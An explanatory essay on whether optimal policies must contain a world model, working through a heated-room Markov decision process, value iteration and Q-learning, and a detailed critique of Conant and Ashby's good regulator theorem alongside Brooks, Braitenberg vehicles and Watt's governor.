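# Must an optimal policy build a model of its environment?

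## Policies, models and two claims that are easily confused

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. The agent could be a thermostat, an autopilot, a chess program or an animal looking for food. Several fields study what makes one policy better than another, including control theory, cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) and reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward). They share an old question, which is whether every agent that acts as well as possible must contain a model of its environment, meaning information that could be used to predict how the environment behaves.

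In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby answered yes in a paper on regulators, which in cybernetics are the parts that act on a system to control an outcome. Many reinforcement learning researchers assume the opposite. The disagreement is partly real, but it also comes from confusing the claim that a model can produce the best behaviour with the claim that only a model can. Separating these claims takes a few definitions and one example small enough to solve by hand.

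### A room with a heater

Suppose a controller checks a room once an hour, finds it cold or warm, and either runs the heater for that hour or leaves it idle. The states are cold and warm, and the actions are heating and idling. The controller earns 10 points for each hour that begins warm and loses 5 for each hour of heating.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Heat | Warm, for certain | −5 |
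| Cold | Idle | Cold, for certain | 0 |
| Warm | Heat | Warm, for certain | 5 |
| Warm | Idle | Warm or cold, probability ½ each | 10 |

The third column is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. The fourth is the reward function. In their survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write these functions as T(s, a, s′) and R(s, a), where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. A process of this kind is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

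A policy for the room assigns an action to each state. (More generally, a policy may depend on the whole history of inputs, and may give a probability for each action.) With two states and two actions, there are four policies that involve no chance. Policies are usually ranked by their expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Here γ = ½, so a point earned next hour is worth half a point now.

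On this measure, heating when cold and idling when warm is worth 2 points from a cold start and 14 from a warm one. Never heating is worth 0 and about 13.3, and the two remaining policies are each worth 0 and 10. The first policy is optimal because no other policy beats it from either start. A policy is optimal only relative to a stated measure. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small process in which a five-step total, a discounted sum and a long-run average each make a different first move best.

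A finite process with discounted rewards always has at least one optimal policy that uses no randomness. It may have several optimal policies, though the room has exactly one.

### The same behaviour from different machinery

A policy is defined only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, so very different mechanisms can compute the same policy.

Any of three controllers could run the room. The first is a planner that stores the whole table above and works out every hour which action has the better prospects. The second is a lookup table with two entries, "cold: heat" and "warm: idle". The third is a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes the heater's circuit, which amounts to a fixed rule. All three heat when the room is cold and idle when it is warm, so an observer who saw only the temperature and the switch could not tell which one was installed. The planner would stand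 out only if, say, the cost of heating rose to 8 points and somebody entered the new figure. It would then stop heating altogether, while the other two would still heat whenever the room was cold.

A world model here means information from which the environment's behaviour can be predicted, usually an approximate transition function. The planner has one, but the lookup table and the strip do not. Let p be the probability that a warm, unheated room stays warm, which is ½ in our example. Heating when cold and idling when warm is optimal for every p from 0 to 1, though at exactly 0 it ties with the other policies. So even someone who knew everything else about the room could learn nothing about p from the lookup table's two entries.

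*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on Conant and Ashby's result, relies on the same distinction. A regulator may produce the same outputs as one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on the reconstruction, but this does not imply that it reconstructs anything itself.

### Some optimal policy, every optimal policy

The two claims can now be put exactly. The existence claim is that for *some* optimal policy there is *some* mechanism that computes it by means of a model. The necessity claim is that for *every* optimal policy, *every* mechanism that computes it contains or builds a model. In symbols, let O be the set of optimal policies, C(π) the set of mechanisms that compute policy π, and M(m) the statement that mechanism m has a model:

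Existence: ∃π ∈ O, ∃m ∈ C(π): M(m)

Necessity: ∀π ∈ O, ∀m ∈ C(π): M(m)

The room makes the existence claim true, because the planner works, and the necessity claim false, because the strip works too. One case of this kind is enough to show that existence does not imply necessity. (The converse inference is sound, provided that there is an optimal policy and something that computes it.)

There are two gaps between the claims, because each quantifies over both policies and mechanisms. A problem may have many optimal policies, only some of which call for a model, and many mechanisms may produce the same policy. A proof that the optimal policy is unique closes only the first gap. The room has a unique optimal policy, yet the necessity claim still fails there. It is a mistake to conclude that an optimal regulator uses a model from a proof that one may treat it *as if* it did.

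An engineer could choose those two entries without understanding the room, by running each of the four candidate policies for a month and keeping the one that scored best. Kaelbling and colleagues count direct search among behaviours, which includes genetic algorithms, as one of the two main strategies for reinforcement-learning problems. A defender of necessity might point out that the engineer often does use a model of the room to write the entries, but that model is in the engineer's head, and the device holds only the result.

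### With a transition function and without one

The planner in the room is no special case. For any process with finitely many states and actions, a known transition function and reward function suffice to compute an optimal policy, and this proves the existence claim for all such processes. The standard method is value iteration. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the best policy. Value iteration starts from arbitrary guesses at these values and improves them in sweeps. In each sweep it computes, for every state and action,

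Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the action may lead. The new V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) for that state.

Starting from zero, two sweeps over the room bring the guesses to 0 for cold and 12.5 for warm. In the third sweep, heating a cold room is worth −5 + ½ × 12.5 = 1.25 and idling in one is worth 0, so V(cold) becomes 1.25. Heating a warm room is worth 5 + ½ × 12.5 = 11.25 and idling in one is worth 10 + ½ × (½ × 12.5 + ½ × 0) = 13.125, so V(warm) becomes 13.125. Both values are still below the true 2 and 14, but they already pick out the better action in each state. In general, the values converge only in the limit, but the policy of taking the action with the highest estimated value is certain to be optimal after finitely many sweeps.

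Each sweep of value iteration takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That product is eight for the room, but a billion for a process with ten actions and ten thousand states. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how artificial and biological agents might predict the future, describes value iteration as powerful but too cumbersome for large state spaces.

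Value iteration also needs the transition function. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does not. It keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its running estimate of the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, it adjusts a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

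The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. In this example, every entry starts at zero and α = ½. In the first hour the room is warm, and the controller leaves the heater idle, earns 10 points and finds that the room has turned cold, so Q(warm, idle) rises to 5. In the next hour it heats the room, loses 5 points and finds the room warm, so Q(cold, heat) becomes ½ × (−5 + ½ × 5) = −1.25. Heating a cold room now looks worse than leaving it cold, which is wrong, but later hours will correct this as the estimates for the warm room rise. The method uses only the state that actually came next and never estimates the probability that an unheated room stays warm.

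Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these entries converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every state and action, infinitely many trials of each, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. They wrote that the method lets agents learn to act optimally "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

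So the two methods find the same policy for the room. Researchers call value iteration model-based because it selects actions by predicting their consequences with a world model, and Q-learning model-free because it makes no such predictions. A later overview of the field, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), warns that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment to find a good policy.

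The line between model-free and model-based methods is less sharp than the names suggest, and Watkins and Dayan conclude that there is "more of a continuum" between them. To prove their theorem, they imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards into a deck that can be used to replay an artificial version of the environment. The Q-values at any moment are exactly optimal for that artificial environment, and as the deck grows, its transition probabilities approach the real ones. The learner never needs the deck. But if it kept its experiences and replayed them without limit, it would compute the best actions for the environment as sampled so far, as a model-based method does.

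### Entropy, mutual information and posterior

The room's controller could observe the state directly, but many regulators cannot. The later arguments about those regulators use a few ideas from probability and information theory, which a simple example with a coin is enough to explain.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits because the outcome is certain. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by how low it kept the entropy of the outcome.

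The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction, in bits, in the entropy of one when the other is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls the result. If the friend is always right, the mutual information between the call and the coin is 1 bit. If the friend errs at random one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits, and if the friend calls without looking, it is zero.

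A posterior is the probabilities one should assign to the possible states of a system given the evidence. For example, a bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and you draw one without looking, so each has probability ½. You toss it and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads and the fair coin had an even chance, so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability that you drew the two-headed coin is ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔. A second head would raise this to ⅘, and a tail on any toss would reduce it to zero.

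A posterior can also be a compact summary. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is initially equally likely, then after n tosses with w heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Kaelbling and colleagues use this formula for gambling machines that either pay or do not. Three heads in four tosses give ⅔, whatever their order, so the two counts contain all the information in the sequence that is relevant to future tosses. For a system that changes over time, the corresponding procedure is to predict the next state with the transition function, then correct the prediction by Bayes' rule when a new observation arrives (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

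### The positions in dispute

Conant and Ashby hold that a model is always necessary, at least for regulators that are both as successful and as simple as possible. The opposing view is that a model is one means among several. Zhu, who argues for world models, still grants that finding a good policy does not always require an explicit model of the environment's dynamics. The room example and Q-learning make this hard to deny.

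Others hold that a model becomes necessary once the task meets certain conditions. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls Conant and Ashby's claim "simply false" in the ordinary sense of "making a model". It then proves a narrower result for regulators that must store information for later use, are penalized for storing it, and do not know in advance which task it will serve. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, one can extract a model of its environment from its policy. Neither result conflicts with the example of the metal strip, which has one task, one goal and no memory.

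The parties also differ over what a model is. Conant and Ashby require only that the regulator's output be a function of the system's state. The metal strip meets that standard, but it is not a model of the room if a model must be a transition function. Q-learning is harder to classify. It never estimates the probability p that idling leaves a warm room warm, but anyone who knows the rewards and the discount factor can work out p from its finished table. The table gives 2 for the better action when cold and 14 for idling when warm, so 14 = 10 + ½ × [14p + 2(1 − p)], and p = ½. With three or more possible next states, one such equation would not be enough.

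## The claim that every good regulator must be a model

By 1970 people were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banks. Most regarded a model as helpful but optional, since another method might work as well. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that good regulation requires a model. They saw two uses for such a proof.

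One implication of the claim is practical. An engineer who has to regulate the traffic around an airport may fear that modelling it first will be wasted work. If every good regulator needs a model, the work isn't wasted, and the engineer knows to start there.

The other use concerned the brain. Many people had suggested only that the brain might work by building models of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby reasoned that a brain is a regulator for its owner's survival, so neurophysiologists could use a theorem about all good regulators to work out what to look for. They argued that a theory of regulation would let scientists judge how efficiently a brain regulates, just as knowledge of pumping lets hydraulic engineers judge how efficiently a heart pumps. They ended the paper by writing that the brain "must" model its environment and that this could no longer be in question.

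### What they meant by regulation and by a model

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with five sets: the disturbances D, the events S in the system, the events R in the regulator, the possible outcomes Z, and the good outcomes G, a subset of Z. In their example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. D includes the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. S is the motion of bird and gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of shots that hit. The regulator is good if the outcome is in G whatever the disturbance.

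Regulators differ in where their information comes from. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. If icy air blows over the cow, however, nerves in the skin register the cold before the blood cools, so the cow's temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call this cause-controlled regulation, and argue that only this kind can, even in principle, hold an outcome perfectly constant. Most of their paper is about cause-controlled regulators.

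Conant and Ashby had more trouble defining "model". A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model, as is a relief map of Switzerland with the heights exaggerated, and perhaps a subway map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else. Mathematics didn't supply one either, since isomorphism (sameness of structure) seemed to have as many definitions as "model". They admitted that an author could seemingly make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions, including the claim in their own title.

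Conant and Ashby use a weak definition of a model. A regulator models a system if the regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, or, as they put it, "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

### The proof

The theorem concerns a simpler situation than the hunter's. The system is in state s with probability p(s). The regulator sees the state and takes action r with probability p(r|s). The state and action fully determine the outcome, z = ψ(r, s). The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Conant and Ashby preferred entropy to a numerical measure of error because entropy still applies when outcomes are categories without numerical values, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

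Here is a small case with three states, three actions and three outcomes. Each state has probability ⅓, and each cell gives the outcome ψ(r, s).

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose a regulator responds to s₂ with r₂ and to s₃ with r₃, but responds to s₁ with r₁ or r₂, chosen by a fair coin toss. The outcome is z₁ in s₂, in s₃ and in half the cases of s₁, so z₁ has probability ⅚ and z₃ has probability ⅙. The entropy of the outcome is ⅚ log₂(6/5) + ⅙ log₂ 6, or about 0.65 bits.

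If the coin is biased so that the regulator takes r₁ nine times in ten when it sees s₁, the entropy falls to about 0.21 bits. If the regulator always takes r₁ there, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is 0. Biasing the coin toward r₂ instead raises the entropy, which reaches 0.92 bits when the regulator always takes r₂ in s₁.

The central lemma of the proof generalizes this. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of these two outcomes, with a at least as large as b. If the regulator takes the first action slightly more often in that state, it moves a small probability Δ from b to a. Only two terms of the entropy change, and their sum becomes

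−(a + Δ) log₂(a + Δ) − (b − Δ) log₂(b − Δ).

The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is log₂[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)], which is negative for every Δ above zero. The entropy therefore falls, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, which makes the outcome a function of the state.

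This does not yet make the *action* a function of the state. In the table, r₂ and r₃ both turn s₂ into z₁, so a regulator could choose between them at random in s₂ and still achieve an entropy of 0. The last step of the proof removes this randomness. For each state, Conant and Ashby pick one of the actions that the regulator uses there, raise its probability to 1 and lower the others to 0. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator, which they call the simplest optimal regulator, is also optimal. Its action is a function h of the system's state, and this is the theorem's conclusion.

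(They assume for convenience that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest entropy. The table violates this, because answering s₁, s₂ and s₃ with r₃, r₁ and r₂ produces z₂ every time. The argument works for each such distribution separately, so the assumption costs nothing.)

### From "every" to "some"

The regulator that tosses a coin between r₂ and r₃ is optimal, but by the paper's own definition it is not a model. Conant and Ashby grant in their comments on the theorem that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", a reguland being the system under regulation, and add that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. The paper's title is therefore false as stated. The proof establishes that whenever there is an optimal regulator, there is also one whose action is a function of the state. This is an existence claim, though the word "simplest" in the theorem makes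 it look like a necessity claim.

"Simple" also has a narrow meaning here, only that the regulator does not randomize. A list with a million different entries therefore counts as simple, but a lever that wobbles at random between two equally good positions does not, even though an engineer might well find the lever easier to build.

Even if one accepts the preference for regulators that do not randomize, a regulator whose action is a function of the state need not be a model in any ordinary sense, because its action may reveal little or nothing about the state. The regulator that responds to the three states with r₁, r₂ and r₃ reveals the state completely, so the mutual information between action and state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Another optimal regulator responds with r₁, r₃ and r₃. It treats s₂ and s₃ alike, so its action carries only 0.92 bits about the state. If the entry for r₃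 in s₁ were z₁ instead of z₂, r₃ would produce z₁ in every state, and a regulator that always chose r₃ would also be optimal. Its action would carry no information about the state, but it would still be a model of the system under the theorem, because a constant is a function.

The abstract of the 1970 paper makes a stronger claim, that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system", which would normally require a one-to-one correspondence between their states. The theorem establishes only a mapping, which can merge any number of states.

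A regulator that copies the state is the opposite extreme from the stuck regulator. If the state and the action are both numbers, and the outcome is the difference between them, then this regulator holds the outcome at zero. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that it would count as a model of the system even if the system were very complex, and calls this notion of "model" "rather silly". The copier carries all the information about the present state, but it could not predict anything.

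The copier passes the test because the proof assumes that the regulator already sees the state. The 1970 paper begins with a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but the proof begins with p(r|s), the regulator's behaviour given the state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that these are different problems and that the paper never mentions the switch. The regulator in the proof doesn't have to infer anything, as a hunter must when working out from a glimpse where the pheasant will be. Its designer may need to know ψ and p(s), but, as with the heater's two-entry table, the device itself need not contain that knowledge.

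The same switch makes the theorem awkward to apply to everyday devices. A room thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather or the open window. Conant and Ashby maintain that their theorem covers such error-controlled devices as well. It can fit them if we divide time into steps and count the temperature at the start of each step as part of the system's state. But a real thermostat and its room act on each other continuously, and a diagram in which S and R come first and Z follows leaves out this loop.

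Conant and Ashby also write that if the probabilities of the states drift, the best mapping may change, so a changing system needs "a time-varying model". Suppose that s₂ always leads to z₁ and s₃ always leads to z₂, while in s₁ the regulator can choose either outcome. If the three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, choosing z₁ gives an entropy of 0.88 bits and choosing z₂ gives 1 bit. If s₂ and s₃ swap probabilities, z₂ becomes the better choice. A regulator that noticed the swap and adapted would need some information about how often each state occurs, which is closer to a model as most people use the word. But the theorem only identifies the best mapping for a given set of probabilities, and does not cover how a regulator might discover that they have changed.

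### A theorem known by its title

The paper has nevertheless become a classic. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary in the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, Crutchfield connects it with modern information theory and the study of nonlinear dynamics. Neuroscientists and psychologists cite it too. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, which asks whether theorems of this family hold only trivially, describes a 2020 robotics paper of advice for new graduate students that cited the theorem as showing that anyone who learns an optimal policy also learns a model.

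The claim is true only because of how the paper defines a model. The mapping h is a policy, and any optimal policy that does not randomize is what Conant and Ashby call a model. Q-learning, which estimates future rewards but never predicts the next state, ends with such a policy, so under this definition a model-free method produces a model. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether an agent needs a world model, which is the question people usually cite it to answer.

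The misreading may have lasted partly because the paper is hard to read. When the mathematician John Baez wrote about it in 2016, he complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, and he offered a guess at the core of the theorem. He also noticed that the theorem does not cover every good regulator.

One obstacle is the paper's formula for a good regulator, ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ, where φ gives the system's state for each disturbance and ρ gives the regulator's action. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, interprets the formula using Ashby's earlier treatment of regulation as a game, in which a table shows the outcome of each pair of moves. On this reading, one keeps only the part of the table with good outcomes, and the regulator's moves must come from that part. In more familiar notation, the outcome ψ(ρ(d), φ(d))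 must lie in G, the set of good outcomes, for every disturbance d. This is a sensible definition of a good regulator, but the theorem doesn't use it, since the proof replaces the requirement of good outcomes with one of low entropy.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar criticisms that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim. It names the internal model principle as a more rigorous counterpart in control theory. In its classical form, for linear systems and under certain hypotheses, a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

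### Reliable outcomes and good outcomes

Replacing G with entropy also changes the regulator's goal. Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not how desirable it is. Suppose z₁ in the three-by-three table is a safe landing and z₂ is a crash. The regulator that produces z₂ every time achieves an entropy of 0, so it is optimal, and because it does not randomize, it is also a "model" of the system.

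The room with the heater is another example. If the controller never heats, the room eventually stays cold permanently, with an entropy of 0. The policy that earns the most points leaves the room warm in two thirds of the hours and cold in the rest, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. So low entropy is not sufficient for good regulation, and in this room it is not necessary either.

One defense of Conant and Ashby is that they list other measures of success and say which one they are using. On this reading, a "good" regulator is one that keeps outcomes predictable, and they never claimed that it maximizes anybody's utility (a number for how desirable an outcome is). This defends the mathematics, but it does less to support the conclusion about the brain, because an animal's survival depends on keeping its temperature at the right level, not just a predictable one.

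A more ambitious defence tries to express utility as entropy. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so we can attach more randomness to worse ones. We first subtract a constant so that every utility is negative, then attach to each outcome z a set of random coin tosses with an entropy of −U(z) bits. An outcome with a utility of −3, for example, comes with three fair tosses. A regulator that minimises the entropy of Z′, the outcome together with its tosses, then has an incentive to avoid bad outcomes.

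The construction fails in this form because the entropy of Z′ is H(Z) − E[U], where E[U] is the expected utility, and the H(Z) term still penalizes variety in outcomes. A regulator that always produces the same outcome, with utility −2, has lower expected utility than one that produces four different outcomes with equal probability, each with utility −1. But the entropy of Z′ is 2 bits for the first regulator and 2 + 1 = 3 bits for the second, so minimizing entropy selects the worse one.

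The correction is to attach −U′(z) bits instead, where

U′(z) = mU(z) − log₂ p(z) + c,

with m a positive constant and c any constant that keeps U′ from rising above zero. The average of −log₂ p(z) is H(Z) itself, so the unwanted term cancels and the entropy of Z′ becomes −mE[U] − c. Minimizing it is now the same as maximizing expected utility.

In this construction, the number of tosses attached to an outcome depends on the outcome's probability, which depends on the regulator being assessed. The condition on c also limits how improbable an outcome may be. The 1970 proof requires the outcome to be a function of state and action, but Z′ also contains fresh coin tosses. So the construction shows that entropy can stand in for utility, but it does not extend the theorem to regulators that pursue good outcomes.

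### Two repairs and what they leave open

A simpler approach, and one of two repairs in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is to put utility into the theorem directly. If the regulator sees the state, an optimal regulator takes only actions whose outcome has the highest utility available in that state. When several actions qualify, we can choose one, which makes the action a function of the state. A regulator that reliably crashes no longer counts as optimal. Replacing entropy with utility therefore changes what the theorem means by "good" but not the form of its conclusion.

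The other repair drops the assumption that the regulator is given the state directly. The regulator instead receives an input X from which it could work out the state exactly. In the three-by-three case, X might be a dial reading from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 occur only in s₁, 3 and 4 only in s₂, and 5 and 6 only in s₃. A regulator that answers reading 3 with r₂ and reading 4 with r₃ is optimal, since both actions turn s₂ into z₁. But it treats the two readings differently for no benefit, and the essay excludes this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby excluded needless randomization. After this exclusion, the regulator's action depends only on the state that the reading indicates.

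This result has more content, because the regulator now behaves as if it first worked out the state from the dial. But a six-entry list pairing each reading with an action produces the same behavior, and no part of the list represents the state.

With both repairs together, the regulator no longer needs enough information to identify the state. For each input x it should choose the action r with the highest expected utility,

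Σ P(s|x) u(ψ(r, s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and u is the utility of the outcome. The input enters this formula only through P(s|x), which is the posterior. Two inputs with the same posterior therefore pose exactly the same problem, and a regulator without unnecessary variation will answer them in the same way. So the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior.

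*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* leaves open whether this also holds when success means low entropy. Expected utility can be maximized for one input at a time, but entropy depends on all the outcomes together, so the best action for one input may depend on the actions taken for others. For finite problems like these, the result does hold, for much the same reason as the lemma. If the responses to all other inputs are fixed, the outcome probabilities depend only on how often the regulator takes each action across the inputs that share a posterior. Entropy is a concave function of these frequencies, so a mixture of actions gives at least as much entropy as the weighted average of what each action would give alone. Some single action, taken for every input in the group, therefore does at least as well as any mixture.

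Even so, a regulator's choices can be a function of the posterior without the regulator computing it. Suppose again that a coin is drawn from a bag containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. A regulator watches several tosses and earns a point if it then correctly guesses which coin was drawn. The posterior probability of the two-headed coin rises with each head, to ⅔, then ⅘, and so on, but drops to zero if a tail appears. One optimal regulator updates this number after each toss and guesses "two-headed" whenever it is above ½. Another is a single switch that starts at "two-headed" and flips permanently to "fair" when a tail appears. The two regulators always make the same guess, which is a function of the posterior, but the switch has only two positions, so it cannot distinguish ⅔ from ⅘. To prove that a regulator must store the posterior itself, the essay has to add a penalty for using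 memory and a task that the regulator finds out about only later.

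## The claim that models are optional: simpler optimal policies

Every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so a lookup table can store one whenever the agent can observe the state. An agent that only looked up actions in the table would act optimally without predicting anything. The claim that an optimal policy requires a model is therefore false for all such processes, unless the table itself counts as a model. This is the main argument that models are optional, and it does not depend on convenient examples such as the metal strip in the heated room.

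### Four ways to act without predicting

The simplest mechanism always takes the same action, which is optimal when one action is best in every state. If heating the room cost nothing, the controller could heat all the time and would not need a thermometer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give the example of a doorstop, which does its job just by being there. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator, even a doorstop, as having beliefs about its environment. But they call this interpretation of the doorstop trivial, because its supposed beliefs never change.

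A reactive rule computes the action from the present observation, by a formula or, as in the metal strip, a physical linkage. Such a rule can be optimal whenever the present observation contains everything relevant to the future. If the observation leaves something out, such as which of two identical corridors a robot is in, a mechanism with memory may do better. The memory can be very small. The switch for guessing which coin came out of the bag stores only whether a tail has appeared.

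A lookup table can store any deterministic policy over a finite set of observations, including one that no simple formula describes, although the table can become very large.

An agent can also store action values, as Q-learning does, and take the action with the highest value in its current state. These values estimate future reward, so the agent looks ahead in one sense, but it never predicts the next state.

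### The world as its own model

In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that artificial intelligence should begin with simple but complete machines like these, such as robotic insects, that sense and act in the real world. The usual approach was to build an internal description of the robot's surroundings and use it to plan. *Brooks* (2003), a short university summary of his theory, gives his slogan as "Use the world as its own model", meaning that the robot should keep sensing its surroundings.

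The argument is that a robot that can easily look at its surroundings again does not need an internal description of them. The description takes effort to build and goes out of date when something moves, while looking again provides current information. This argument holds exactly in a Markov decision process with an observable state, because once the agent knows the present state, a record of earlier observations cannot improve its choice.

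However, looking again cannot reveal what is out of sight, or what would follow from an action that nobody has taken. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* mentions Clark and Toribio's argument that some tasks are "representation hungry", including long-range planning about absent things. Brooks's position may have been milder than his slogan. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its main title with his best-known paper, quotes his later remark that people often criticized that paper for advocating no representation at all. In the same review, he questions the assumption that a machine needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies and tracks each object.

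The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already imagined even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels, and each sensor sets the speed of one wheel. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle heads for the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer.

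Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression, though the vehicles differ only in their wiring. Neither vehicle contains a map or an estimate of where the lamp is. If success means only reaching the lamp, and the vehicle with crossed wires reaches it every time, then its policy is optimal.

Smart (2020) explains in *Planet Braitenberg* that these thought experiments explore how simple control systems interact with well-placed sensors and motors. The vehicle's behaviour depends heavily on this placement. If both sensors were at the same point, their readings would always be equal and the vehicle could not steer. Braitenberg also drew a lesson for observers, the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page about a simulator of the machines, it means that guessing a mechanism from its behaviour is much harder than building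 a mechanism that produces the behaviour. An observer who sees purposeful movement may therefore assume that a machine's mechanism is far more complex than it is.

### The steam engine's governor

James Watt wanted the flywheel of a steam engine to turn at a constant speed while the load and the steam pressure varied. He connected the wheel to an upright spindle that carried two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outward and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the wheel slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

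In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the wheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, makes the adjustment, and starts again. Those calculations require information about how the valve affects the pressure and how the pressure affects the wheel. Watt's governor achieves the same result without calculating anything.

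Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor works without representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else, and he offered it as a reference point for theories of the mind. Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the wheel. The speed of a wheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle that the linkage could use. Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that correlation alone does not make one thing a representation of another, but he counts the angle as a representation because the valve mechanism uses the information it carries.

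Van Gelder argues against this reading, first, that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they describe the arms rising as the wheel speeds up and thereby closing the valve, which amounts to the same thing. Van Gelder also observes that the arms lag behind the wheel except at equilibrium, so angle and speed do not correlate properly. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. Van Gelder's deepest objection is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too complex to describe as one thing representing another. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a thing can stand in for something that it also influences.

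Bechtel's account convincingly describes what the arms are for, but it does not give the governor a world model. On his account, the arms represent the wheel's current speed, much as a thermometer represents the current temperature. Nothing in the device represents how the speed would change if the valve opened further, as a transition function would. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that explains behaviour through predictions. But being able to describe a device this way does not show that it computes predictions.

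The governor has a different weakness as an example: it is not quite optimal. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, so the arms have to hang lower, which happens only if the wheel turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its previous speed. The governor is good evidence that adequate control needs no world model, but not that optimal control needs none.

### How little an optimal policy can reveal

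One example of optimal control has two states, A and B. The agent gets 1 point per step in B and nothing in A. In either state it can stay, which always succeeds, or try to switch. Switching from A to B succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the agent remains in A. Switching from B to A always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9.

For every q above 0, the only optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B. This is true whether the agent's attempts succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Someone who already knew that q was above 0 would therefore learn nothing more about q from seeing the optimal policy. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the policy and q is zero.

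The values of the states are different. Staying in B for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The value of A satisfies

V(A) = 0.9 × [10q + (1 − q)V(A)], so V(A) = 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

This is about 8.2 when q is 0.5 and about 4.7 when q is 0.1. An agent that has learned accurate action values by Q-learning therefore has information about q without estimating it, just as one could work out p from the heater's finished table.

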